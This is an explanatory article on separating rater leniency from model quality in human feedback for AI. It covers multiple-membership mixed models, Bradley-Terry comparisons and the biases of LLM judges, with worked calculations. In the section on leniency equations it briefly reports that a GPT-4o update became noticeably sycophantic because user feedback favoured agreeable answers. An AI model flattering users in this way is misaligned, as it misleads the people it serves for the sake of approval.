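# Separating rater leniency from model quality in human feedback with multiple-membership models

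## What is rater leniency, and how can it be mistaken for model quality?

In artificial intelligence, human feedback means people's judgements of AI outputs, such as a score for an answer, a thumbs up, or a choice between two drafts. Developers use these judgements to train and rank AI models. Often a language model, called an LLM judge, does the judging instead of a person. A rater is any person or model that judges an output, such as a paid annotator, a volunteer voter, an expert or an LLM judge.

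A rater's leniency is how far their scores lie above those an average rater would give the same outputs, and severity is the negative of leniency. If lenient raters score most of one AI model's outputs, that AI model will look better than it is. Education researchers have long had a similar problem, since a pupil's test score can reflect the work of several teachers. Much of the work on multiple-membership models, statistical models that let one score depend on several such influences, comes from education research. These models build on a much simpler equation in which each score has one rater.

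### Kinds of feedback and what developers do with them

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the largest decision in collecting feedback is whether to ask for ratings or rankings. A rating gives a number to a single output, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. A thumbs up or down is also a rating, with only two values. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines both as rules that take one output and return one number. A comparison takes two outputs and puts them in order. Some forms ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and record the reply as a number from 1 to 5. This number measures a preference between two answers and doesn't score either one, even though it looks like a rating.

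Developers mostly train on comparisons, partly because they assume people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Leniency is easiest to see in ratings, and whether it matters when a rater chooses between two answers is a separate question.

Developers use human feedback to train language models through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its usual stages. Developers first take a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Then they collect comparisons between its outputs and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a given answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where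 it started. People don't rate most of the answers in that last stage. The reward model scores them instead, so a distortion in the ratings or comparisons used to fit it can affect answers that no rater ever saw.

The other use of feedback is to rank models. On the public website Arena, users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a statistical model for paired comparisons turns the votes into a leaderboard. The same feedback can serve both purposes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a training signal for an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI also looks at these ratings when it tests a new version on a small number of users before release.

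### Leniency, centrality and halo

Research on rater errors is much older than language models. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) drew on three-quarters of a century of it to catalogue rater effects, three of which come up often in work on AI.

Leniency shifts a rater's whole set of scores. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, describe severity as a drop in a rater's average score that the quality of the performances does not explain, and leniency as the opposite. For example, in *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of how to judge the psychological safety of chatbots, three LLM judges scored the same material. Gemini gave an average score of 4.56, GPT-5 gave 4.05 and Claude gave 3.67.

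Centrality pulls scores toward the middle of the scale. For example, a rater using a scale from 1 to 7 might give only 3s, 4s and 5s, so that a fabricated answer gets a 3 and a superb one gets a 5. That rater's average may be exactly right, but the difference between good and bad AI models still comes out too small.

Halo occurs when one impression influences scores that ought to be separate. A rater who admires a summary's prose may give it full marks for factual accuracy without checking the facts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited twelve LLM judges marking student essays and found halo in their scores too. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved it among the cheaper judges.

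Jin and Eckes call severity, together with leniency, arguably the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. It is a particular concern in rankings of AI models because people compare models by their average scores, which leniency directly shifts.

### An equation for one score

The simplest statistical model of a rating is a sum:

score = μ + q + u + e

Here μ is the overall mean score. The AI model's quality, q, is how far above or below μ its outputs would score on average with the whole population of raters. The rater's leniency is u. The error, e, covers everything else, such as an unusually hard question or a rater's passing mood. If μ is 5, an AI model of quality +0.5 and a rater of leniency −1 should produce scores of 4.5, give or take the error.

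Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use an equation of the same form to follow one AI agent over several months. They replace the quality term with the agent's state at a given time.

Real scores come in whole steps, and psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, often move the sum to a different scale for that reason. In the many-facet Rasch model, the sum gives the log-odds that a rater picks category k over the category just below it:

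log-odds = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − height of step k

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fit this to human ratings of machine-written summaries. Their version lets step heights differ between raters, so it can pick up centrality as well as severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a version with shared steps to LLM raters that label hate speech. As in the plain sum, quality and leniency enter as separate terms, and neither changes the size of the other.

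Leniency in these equations is relative to other raters, so correcting for it cannot remove the effect of a taste that all raters share. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. If nearly every user likes flattery, flattery raises q, and adjusting for differences between users would not remove that increase.

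### Two equal AI models with unequal scores

Suppose that AI models A and B both deserve a 5. A lenient rater adds 1 point to everything and a severe rater subtracts 1. Each AI model receives 100 scores, but the lenient rater gives 80 of A's and only 20 of B's. Leaving random error aside, the scores look like this:

| AI model | From the lenient rater | From the severe rater | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
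| A | 80 scores of 6 | 20 scores of 4 | 5.6 |
| B | 20 scores of 6 | 80 scores of 4 | 4.4 |

A's 1.2-point lead comes entirely from which rater scored which responses. In general, the raw gap equals the true gap plus the sum, over all raters, of each rater's leniency times the difference between their share of A's scores and their share of B's. Here, that is 0 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 + (0.2 − 0.8) × (−1) = 1.2.

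Collecting more scores in the same proportions would not help. With 8,000 and 2,000 scores instead of 80 and 20, the gap would still be 1.2, and it would look even more significant in an ordinary significance test. Even with 100 scores for each AI model and a typical error of one point, the gap would be more than six standard errors from zero. Repeated scoring by one LLM judge has the same weakness. Sunkavalli found that it made the judge's scores more stable without making them accurate.

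Comparing A with B within each rater's scores does help. The lenient rater gave both a 6 and the severe rater gave both a 4, so the gap is zero in each case. The rater's leniency is part of both scores, and subtraction removes it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI, makes the equivalent point that when two AI models answer the same test question, its difficulty adds the same constant to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

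Leniency cancels in a comparison only if each rater scored both AI models and did not receive A's answers to the easy questions and B's answers to the hard ones. *aipsy-judge* describes leniency alone as tolerable because a uniform shift cancels in comparisons. That is right when every judge scores every AI model equally often, but in the table above the raw means are wrong even though both shifts are uniform.

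Uneven assignment can also hide a real difference. Zhang and Esposito followed an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. One reviewer scored all the recordings of its live interviews until late May, when a stricter colleague joined and took over about half of them. Between early May and early August, the average raw score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. With the reviewers' effects removed, it rose by 0.48. The agent had improved, but the harsher average scoring hid most of the improvement.

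### What agreement between raters leaves out

Developers usually check whether raters agree, often by using a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Adding a constant to one rater's scores doesn't change the correlation. If one rater gives four answers 3, 4, 5 and 6 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the raters are two points apart on every answer.

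Sunkavalli's audit has an example of this. Twelve LLM judges marked 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school examination on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Correlation with the human scores barely distinguished Llama 3.3 70B (0.50) from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.53). But Llama's scores averaged 30 points above the human ones and Sonnet's averaged 189 points below, a difference of 219 points on the same essays. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and are not a firm standard of what each essay deserved, but the 219-point difference does not depend on them because it is the gap between the two judges' own averages.

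Measures of exact agreement are better at detecting differences in leniency, because two raters who always give identical scores are equally lenient. But raters can have respectable agreement and still differ. If two raters give the same score to 80% of outputs and one of them scores the remaining 20% a point lower, that rater is harsher by 0.2 points on average, which may be enough to reorder two AI models of similar quality.

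Agreement among raters also cannot reveal a fault they all share. Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026), in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, point out that consistency indices alone cannot show that ratings are accurate. In the additive equation, leniency shared by every rater becomes part of μ. It does not change the ranking if it raises every AI model's score equally, but it matters a good deal if a developer has promised to release only AI models that average above 4.

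### Fixed effects, random effects and shrinkage

One of the two common ways to estimate each rater's u is as a fixed effect, a separate unknown number for each rater, with no assumption about how those numbers are spread. Zhang and Esposito do this for their three reviewers, using the reviewer who scored every batch as the point of reference. Their results therefore describe the agent on that reviewer's scale and cannot show whether that reviewer's standards were right.

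Fixed effects suit a handful of raters with hundreds of scores each. Feedback on AI models often comes from many raters who each score only a few outputs, so a separate estimate for each rater would be mostly noise. A random effect treats each rater's departure from the average as a draw from a distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and the analyst estimates its width. Statistical models that combine fixed and random effects are called mixed-effects models. In evaluations, the AI models are often the fixed effects, because there are few of them and the goal is to rank those particular models.

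The variance of each distribution is called a variance component, and together the components divide the total variation in the scores by source. In Sunkavalli's essay data, differences between essays on the same topic made up 56.7% of the variance, and differences in severity between judges made up 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from judges who liked or disliked particular essays more than their general severity would predict, and 7.8% came from the same judge scoring the same essay differently on another run. The essay topics and the judges' reactions to them account for the rest. The plain additive equation has no term for a judge's reaction to a particular essay, so it would count that 14.3% as error. These shares depend on the material. If the same judges scored a set of nearly identical essays, severity would make up far more of the total.

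Variance components also determine shrinkage, which is how far an estimated random effect is pulled towards zero. Suppose a new rater's single score is 2 points above what the output deserved. The rater may be lenient, or the difference may be random error. If leniency and error have equal variances, the best estimate of the rater's leniency is 1 point. With equal variances and n scores, the estimate is the rater's average deviation multiplied by n/(n + 1), which is 80% of the deviation after four scores and 99% after ninety-nine. When error variance is large compared with leniency variance, shrinkage is stronger and it takes more scores to reduce it.

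Shrinkage guards against mistaking luck for leniency, but it corrects too little when data are scarce. In the example of A and B, fixed effects remove the whole false gap of 1.2 points, while random effects, again with equal variances, leave about 0.02 points of it. With only ten scores per rater, in the same 80 to 20 proportions, random effects leave about 0.16 points, because the estimates for both raters shrink towards the average and part of their leniency is counted as model quality. All of this assumes that each score comes from exactly one rater, which is no longer true once a reviewer has revised an annotator's label.

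## How does a multiple-membership model divide one score among several raters?

Suppose an annotator, Ana, gives an AI model's answer a 6 and a reviewer, Ben, lowers the score to a 5. The data set keeps only the 5, which depends on how lenient both of them are. A multiple-membership model gives each person a share of this label, for example 60% to Ana and 40% to Ben. Ana and Ben also produce labels alone and with other people, so an analyst can estimate how lenient each of them is from all these labels together.

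### Nested, crossed and multiple-membership structures

In a nested structure, each unit belongs to one unit at the next level up. For example, each label has one rater, and each rater works in one team. In a crossed structure, each label belongs to one rater and one output, but raters and outputs are not nested in each other, because a rater scores many outputs and an output receives scores from many raters. Leckie (2019), in *Cross-classified multilevel models*, gives the example of student essays that every rater scores. In a multiple-membership structure, one label belongs to several raters.

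Browne, Goldstein and Rasbash (2001) draw such structures as diagrams in *Multiple membership multiple classification (MMMC) models*. An arrow runs from each observation to the unit it belongs to, and a pair of arrows means the observation can belong to several units of that kind.

| Structure | Diagram | What one label belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | label → rater → team | One rater, who belongs to one team |
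| Crossed | rater ← label → output | One rater and one output |
| Multiple membership | label ⇉ raters | Two or more raters |

Crossed and multiple-membership structures are easy to confuse because a label belongs to more than one unit in both. In a crossed structure, the units are of different kinds, such as raters and outputs, and each kind has its own variance component. In a multiple-membership structure, the units are of the same kind, such as the raters Ana and Ben, whose leniencies come from one distribution. Ana has the same leniency whether she works alone or with Ben.

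The documentation of lmerMultiMember, an add-on for the statistical language R, compares this approach with two cruder ones, using journal articles with several authors as its example. The first treats every combination of people as a separate unit. "Ana and Ben" would then be a new rater unrelated to Ana, and the model couldn't use her many solo labels to estimate the pair's leniency. The second estimates one set of effects for annotators and another for reviewers, which treats Ana the annotator and Ana the reviewer as two different people. That could be the right choice if she is generous when drafting and strict when checking. Otherwise it splits the data on her for no benefit.

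Real data often combine all of these structures. Browne and colleagues analysed salmonella outbreaks in Danish chicken flocks, which lived in houses nested within farms. Each flock also came from a known mixture of parent flocks, so it belonged to several parent flocks. Farms and parent flocks accounted for similar amounts of variation, and houses for less. A large rating project could have a similar structure, with raters nested in contracting firms, outputs crossed with raters, and two or three raters contributing to each label.

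### The equation and its weights

The equation for a label i is:

scoreᵢ = fixed part + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ uⱼ + eᵢ

The fixed part is μ + q, plus any other known influence, such as the language of the prompt. The sum runs over the raters who contributed to the label. Each rater j has a leniency uⱼ, and the membership weight wᵢⱼ is the share of that leniency that enters label i. *Multiple membership multilevel models* (Leckie, 2019) gives the same equation for pupils with several teachers. It treats the leniencies as independent random effects with variance σ²ᵤ, and the errors have variance σ²ₑ. If a label has only one rater, the weight is 1 and the equation becomes the additive single-rater one.

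Suppose μ + q is 5, Ana's leniency is +1 and Ben's is −0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score is 5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 5.4.

The weights usually sum to 1 because the raters share one score. If Ana and Ben both score 1 point too high, their joint label should also be 1 point too high, however they divided the work. With a weight of 1 each, it would be 2 points too high. Other totals make sense when, for instance, the effects of successive teachers add up, or when a rater compares two answers, which get weights of +1 and −1.

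Analysts normally choose the weights before fitting the model. Leckie gives the example of a pupil who has two lessons a week with one teacher and three with another, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Browne and colleagues suggest weighting nurses by the time they spend with a patient. These weights are assumptions about who influenced the result, and Leckie recommends trying several schemes to see whether the conclusions change.

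The weights also determine how much variance rater leniency adds to a single label, which is σ²ᵤ times the sum of the squared weights. One rater adds the full σ²ᵤ, two equally weighted raters together add half of it, and three add a third, because lenient and severe raters partly cancel out.

### Reviewed, averaged and unsigned labels

When one person drafts a label and another corrects it, it makes more sense to base the weights on how far the reviewer moves the score towards their own opinion than on time spent, because a reviewer may spend ten seconds on a label and still replace the score entirely. If Ana's draft is a 6, Ben would have given a 4, and the final score is a 5, then Ben has moved it halfway and each of them gets a weight of 0.5. A developer could estimate the weights by having reviewers score a sample of outputs before they see the drafts.

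The analyst should not give Ben a weight of zero whenever he leaves a draft unchanged, because the equation assumes the weights are known in advance, and whether Ben changes a draft depends on his own leniency. If the records include Ana's draft score, the analyst can add it as a separate observation attributed to her alone. The draft and the final label then share some of Ana's random error as well as her leniency, so the analysis must allow their errors to be correlated.

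An average of three scores fits the equation exactly. If each score is μ + q + u + e, the average contains one third of each rater's leniency, so the weights are 1/3. The same is true of an average over three LLM judges. Averaging reduces the error from each rater's passing moods, but not the error from an unusually hard question that all three faced, so a data set that mixes single scores with averages needs more than one error variance. When the three separate scores still exist, analysing them is better, because the average doesn't show which rater was more generous.

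A majority vote fits the model only approximately, because one rater's vote changes the result only when the other votes are split. Suppose three raters each give a thumbs up or down and the majority decides. If the other two each give a thumbs up with probability p, independently, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a contested answer with p = 0.5, but only 18% for a good answer with p = 0.9. If a lenient rater's chance of giving a thumbs up is 10 percentage points higher than average, the chance of a positive majority rises by 5 points on the contested answer and by 1.8 points on the good one. An average of the three votes would rise by 3.3 points in both cases. No fixed set of weights can reproduce both majority effects. The simplest remedy is again to analyse the individual votes. Browne and colleagues give a version of the equation for yes-or-no outcomes, in which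 the weighted sum shifts the log-odds.

Some labels have a single rater whose name is missing. For such cases, Hill and Goldstein's *Multilevel modeling of educational data with cross-classification and missing identification for units* (1998) weights each candidate by the probability that they are the right one. If three annotators were on shift and each was equally likely to have written the label, each gets a weight of 1/3. If one of them produced half of that day's labels, that person could get 0.5 instead.

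Hill and Goldstein tested the method on teachers' ratings of pupils' English in the Australian state of Victoria. They did not know which class 460 pupils had attended in 1992, so they gave each of those pupils equal weights for all the classes in their school that year. This let them analyse 6,423 records rather than 5,963. Most estimates were similar with and without the 460 pupils, but the estimated variance between 1994 classes was 0.184 with them and 0.221 without.

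An unsigned label was written by one person, so it differs from an average of several raters' scores even when the weights are identical. Hill and Goldstein point out that the unknown rater still contributes their full variance. With σ²ᵤ = 0.5 and three equally likely raters, the weighted sum accounts for a variance of only 0.167, and the remaining 0.333 must be added to that label's error variance. The method also assumes that names are missing at random. If one careless annotator often forgets to sign, equal weights will attribute much of that person's leniency to colleagues.

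### Why labels with a shared rater are correlated

If Ben is severe, every label he reviews tends to be low, so two labels are correlated whenever they share a rater. *Efficient Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Multiple Membership Linear Mixed Models* (Karl, Yang and Lohr, 2013) makes the same point about pupils who share a teacher. The covariance of two labels is the product of each shared rater's two weights, summed over the shared raters and multiplied by σ²ᵤ.

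Suppose one AI model has 100 labels, each drafted by a different annotator and all reviewed by Ben, whose weight is 0.4. If σ²ᵤ is 0.5, Ben alone adds 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.08 to the variance of the labels' average, which is a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. Adding more labels reviewed by Ben would not reduce it.

Shared raters also connect labels in chains. Suppose Ana and Ben produce one label, Ben and Chloe a second, and Chloe and Dev a third. The first and third labels have no rater in common, but both are correlated with the second. In nested data, an analyst can split the labels into one block per team and handle each block separately. Here the teams share raters, so the analyst has to handle all the labels together.

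### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose one label is 1.0 point above its fixed part and is shared between Ana (weight 0.6) and Ben (weight 0.4). A second label is 0.5 points above its fixed part and belongs to Ana alone. The rater variance is 0.5 and the error variance is 1. We can estimate how lenient Ana and Ben are from these numbers.

Karl and colleagues give the standard prediction formula for mixed-effects models, which in the present notation is:

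predicted u = G S′ V⁻¹ r, where V = S G S′ + R

Here r holds the two residuals, 1.0 and 0.5. S holds the weights, with a row for each label and a column for each rater, and S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped. G holds the rater variances, R holds the error variances, and V holds the variances and covariances of the labels.

```
S  =  | 0.6  0.4 |     G  =  | 0.5  0   |     R  =  | 1  0 |
      | 1    0   |           | 0    0.5 |           | 0  1 |
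```

V contains the variances of the two labels and their covariance. The first label has variance 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) + 1 = 1.26, and the second has variance 0.5 × 1² + 1 = 1.50. The two labels share only one rater, Ana, so their covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30.

```
V  =  | 1.26  0.30 |
      | 0.30  1.50 |
```

We invert the two-by-two matrix V by swapping its diagonal entries, reversing the signs of the other two, and dividing every entry by the determinant, which is 1.26 × 1.50 − 0.30² = 1.80.

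```
V⁻¹  =  (1 / 1.80)  ×  |  1.50  −0.30 |
                       | −0.30   1.26 |
```

**Multiply by the residuals.**

```
V⁻¹ r  =  | (1.50 × 1.0 − 0.30 × 0.5) / 1.80  |  =  | 0.750 |
          | (−0.30 × 1.0 + 1.26 × 0.5) / 1.80 |     | 0.183 |
```

**Multiply by G S′.** This step gives each rater a share of the result according to the weights.

```
G S′  =  | 0.3  0.5 |
         | 0.2  0   |

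Ana:  0.3 × 0.750 + 0.5 × 0.183  =  0.317
Ben:  0.2 × 0.750 + 0   × 0.183  =  0.150
```

Together, the two raters account for 0.6 × 0.317 + 0.4 × 0.150 = 0.25 points of the first residual. The model treats the other 0.75 points as error because shrinkage is strong with only two labels.

Ana's solo label affects the estimate for Ben, although he didn't contribute to it. From the first label alone, the predictions would be 0.238 for Ana and 0.159 for Ben. Her solo label suggests that she is more lenient than that, so the model attributes more of the first label's deviation from its fixed part to her and slightly less to Ben. If her solo label had been 0.5 points below its fixed part, her prediction would have dropped to 0.017 and Ben's would have risen to 0.183.

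Both predictions are still quite uncertain. Even if the fixed part and both variances are known exactly, the standard errors are 0.55 for Ana and 0.68 for Ben, compared with 0.71 for a rater with no labels.

### Crediting each label to one rater

A simpler analysis would credit each label to one person, such as the annotator who drafted it. Leckie warns, citing a 2012 article by Chung and Beretvas, that this underestimates how much the higher-level units (in AI rating, the raters) matter.

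The error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that two raters, drawn at random from a large pool, contribute equally to every label, and the analyst credits each label to only one of them. Two labels credited to Ana each contain half of her leniency, so their covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × σ²ᵤ, where σ²ᵤ is the variance in leniency between raters. The analyst mistakes this covariance for σ²ᵤ itself and reports a quarter of the true figure, for example 0.125 instead of 0.5. The uncredited raters' leniency adds another 0.125 to what looks like random error, and no correction based on the credited raters can remove it.

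Simulations of pupils who change schools give similar results. *The impact of ignoring multiple-membership data structures*, Chung's 2009 dissertation, found that ignoring pupils' earlier schools made the estimated variance between schools too low, the estimated variance between pupils too high, and the estimated effects of school characteristics too small. Many pupils in those data attend only one school. When every label passes through a reviewer, every label belongs to more than one rater, so the bias could well be larger.

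Comparisons between groups of raters also become less reliable. Leckie (2013) explains in *Module 13*, a teaching module on these methods, that the standard errors for teacher characteristics will typically be too small, which leads to false positives. A developer testing whether medical experts score more harshly than other raters could have the same problem. The multiple-membership approach uses a weighted average of the raters' characteristics, so a label that is 0.6 an expert's work and 0.4 a non-expert's has an expertise value of 0.6.

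### Software

Most standard programs for mixed-effects models handle nested and crossed structures, but fewer handle multiple membership. MLwiN, a specialist program from the University of Bristol, fits multiple-membership models by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods. The Centre for Multilevel Modelling's *News in 2025* (2025) announced version 3.17 in December. In R, brms fits multiple-membership models with Bayesian methods, and lmerMultiMember adds support for them to the widely used package lme4. SAS also supports them.

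The default weights differ between programs. brms uses equal weights and rescales them to sum to 1. lmerMultiMember's basic membership matrix has a 1 for every contributor. SAS's *Multimember Effects* describes a default that counts how often each name appears, so a pupil with two different teachers gets a weight of 1 for each, and a pupil with the same teacher in both semesters gets a weight of 2 for that teacher. SAS also has an option that rescales each row to sum to 1. If every label has two equal raters, not rescaling only halves the estimated leniencies. If some labels have one rater and others have two, not rescaling changes the statistical model, because the raters' leniencies are added instead of averaged.

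bml's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an R package that can estimate the weights from the data. An analyst could let the reviewer's weight depend on seniority, for example. This is attractive when nobody knows how much influence reviewers have, but it asks more of the data. In a reviewed label, a reviewer with a small weight and an extreme leniency looks much like one with a large weight and a mild leniency, so labels that reviewers scored alone are especially valuable.

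Large data sets need an efficient method because V has a row and a column for every label, so 100,000 labels give it 10 billion entries. Karl and colleagues use an equivalent formula that instead inverts a matrix with a row and a column for each random effect. With 500 raters and one leniency each, that matrix has 250,000 entries. Their R package, GPvam, also takes advantage of most weights being zero. In their 2013 test on 6,236 scores, GPvam fitted three complex statistical models of teacher effects that SAS failed to fit, the slowest in 114 minutes.

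## Does leniency matter when raters choose between two answers?

A lenient rater who scores two answers adds the same amount to both, so leniency doesn't affect which answer comes out ahead. That makes comparisons safer than ratings for ranking AI models. But raters differ in other ways that do affect their choices, and leniency matters again whenever a rater can reject both answers or has to label a single answer.

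### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard statistical model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that AI model A beats AI model B as:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A quality gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Quality is now measured in log-odds, not in points on a rating scale. Leaderboards often rescale log-odds to match the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or about 2.3 in log-odds.

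*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model is a form of the Rasch model for binary outcomes, which may be why it became popular in education research. Unlike the many-facet Rasch model for ratings, the Bradley-Terry model has no severity term.

### Why leniency cancels

The additive equation for a single score explains why no such term is needed. Suppose a rater with leniency u looks at an answer from A and an answer from B. The rater's impressions of the two are:

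A's answer: μ + q_A + u + e_A

B's answer: μ + q_B + u + e_B

The rater chooses A if the first impression is higher, so only the difference matters:

(μ + q_A + u + e_A) − (μ + q_B + u + e_B) = (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Both μ and u cancel out. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the probability that the rater chooses A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

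Centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale, can cancel too. A rater with this tendency may still see clearly which of two answers is better, and will then choose the same one as a rater who uses the whole scale.

Uneven assignment of lenient raters is therefore harmless here, because the same person always judges both sides.

This protection is lost if different raters score the two answers. Researchers sometimes derive pairs from separate ratings. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with human scores of machine-written summaries. If Ana scored A's answer and Ben scored B's, the difference between the scores includes Ana's leniency minus Ben's. A developer who builds preference pairs from old ratings should take both scores from the same rater or correct them for leniency first.

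### A comparison is a multiple-membership observation

The Bradley-Terry model can also be written as a weighted sum over all the AI models on a leaderboard:

log-odds of A winning comparison i = Σₘ wᵢₘ qₘ

The weight is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other AI model. This is a multiple-membership structure whose units are AI models instead of raters. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this coding for Arena votes, with +1 for the model that gave the right-hand answer.

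A rater's leniency cancels out when they choose between two answers, because it shifts both scores by the same amount. The weights of raters who share a label usually sum to 1, but the weights in a comparison sum to 0, so a leniency of u contributes (1 − 1) × u = 0.

The signs of the weights also determine whether two comparisons that share an object are positively or negatively correlated. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes random effects for the compared objects, which create these correlations. By the covariance rule for shared raters, "A against B" has a positive covariance with "A against C", because A has a weight of +1 in both, and a negative covariance with "C against A", where A's weight is −1.

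Each side of a comparison can have more than one member. Arena uses an extended Bradley-Terry model to rank the AI models, tools and frameworks that make up AI agents. Every part on one side gets +1 and every part on the other gets −1. When an agent with a mediocre AI model and an excellent search tool beats a rival, the AI model therefore doesn't get all the credit.

### Rater effects that do not cancel

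Leniency cancels because it is the same for both answers. Other rater effects depend on which answer came first, how long each one was or how far apart they are in quality. A fuller equation for a rater r who sees A's answer first is:

log-odds of choosing A = a_r (q_A − q_B) + b_r + c_r (L_A − L_B)

| Rater effect | Term | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | a_r, which multiplies the quality gap | A higher value makes the rater choose the better answer more often |
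| Preference for the first position | b_r | A positive value favours whichever answer comes first |
| Taste for length or style | c_r times the difference in length or style, L_A − L_B | A positive value for length favours the longer answer |
| Readiness to declare a tie | A threshold t_r that the log-odds must clear | A higher value turns more wins into ties |

A rater's affinity for a particular AI model does not cancel either. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) models this affinity with a separate random effect for each combination of rater and object.

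Position effects vary between raters. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fitted terms like these to data from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that LLM judges assess. They estimated an average position effect of −0.165, which would give the first of two equal answers a 46% chance of winning. The interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, so the average effect could be zero. The standard deviation between judges was larger, at 0.337. A judge with an effect of +0.337 would choose the first of two equal answers 58% of the time. Human voters may be less susceptible, since Frick and colleagues found minimal left/right bias on Arena.

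Position matters most when the order is unbalanced. In the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA-13B had the opposite imbalance, so a judge's preference for one position would help one model and hurt the other. Presenting every pair in both orders stops either model from benefiting, but the position effect still makes quality gaps look smaller. If the quality gap and the position effect are both 1, the better answer wins 88% of the time in first place and 50% in second. The average is 69%, compared with 73% for a rater with no position effect.

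Raters' preference for longer answers doesn't cancel when they compare two answers, because length is a property of the answers. Katoch and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.163 for standardised length, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.268. An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would have a 54% chance of being preferred. Whether to subtract this effect depends on what the developer means by quality. The correction helps if raters reward padding, but it removes some real quality if longer answers are more useful because they contain more.

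If raters can declare ties, the model needs a threshold, t. Frick and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper model, in which A wins with probability σ(q_A − q_B − t), B wins with probability σ(q_B − q_A − t), and the remainder are ties. Suppose A is better by 0.5. A rater with t = 0.2 chooses A 57% of the time, chooses B 33% of the time and declares a tie 9% of the time. A rater with t = 1 chooses A 38% of the time, chooses B 18% of the time and declares a tie 44% of the time. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 63% of the first rater's remaining votes and 67% of the second's, so A looks better when judged by the rater who ties more often. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives A 62% and 60%.

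Ties are common enough for this to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among the pairs that were nearly even. But two AI models can tie without being equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 Arena contests and found that ties were about a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, which most AI models can answer correctly.

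### Equal leniency, unequal discrimination

Suppose Eva and Finn are both lenient by 1 point, and answer A is better than answer B by 1 point. Eva's discrimination is 2 and Finn's is 0.5.

| Rater | Leniency | Log-odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | +1 | 2 × [(q_A + 1) − (q_B + 1)] = 2 | 88% |
| Finn | +1 | 0.5 × [(q_A + 1) − (q_B + 1)] = 0.5 | 62% |

Changing either rater's leniency to −1 or +3 would not change the last two columns. Eva chooses the better answer more often because she is more sensitive to the difference in quality.

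Discrimination can bring back the problem of uneven assignment. Suppose a third AI model, C, is as good as A. Eva compares A with B, while Finn compares C with B. A wins 88% of the time and C wins 62%. The plain Bradley-Terry model converts these rates to leads over B of 2 and 0.5, so it puts A 1.5 ahead of C even though they are equally good. As with leniency in ratings, more votes in the same pattern would not correct this error.

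Graded comparisons, in which a rater can say that A is "much better", have a similar weakness. Leniency still cancels out, but some raters say "much better" far more readily than others, so the same gap in quality looks larger in their ratings.

### Estimating discrimination with am-ELO

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, estimate each rater's discrimination together with the quality of the AI models. They start from the Elo system, which adjusts two ratings after every contest and so gives different results when the same votes arrive in a different order. They first replace it with a single fit to all the votes, called m-ELO. Then they give each rater k a discrimination parameter θ_k:

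P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(θ_k (R_i − R_j))

Here R is an AI model's rating, and θ_k plays the same role as a_r above. A rater with θ near 0 chooses almost at random. A rater with a negative θ tends to choose the answer from the worse AI model.

The data cannot determine R and θ separately. If the analyst doubles every R and halves every θ, the probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if every R and every θ changes sign, but the ranking reverses. am-ELO prevents both changes by requiring the θs to sum to 1. When the researchers fitted it without this constraint from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its reverse.

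The constraint assumes that the sound raters' total discrimination is greater than that of the contrary raters. If three raters have a true θ of +1 and a fourth has −4, the sum is −1. To make the sum +1, the fit has to reverse every sign, and the ranking then follows the contrary rater. Such an extreme rater is unlikely in a large pool but could matter in a panel of four LLM judges.

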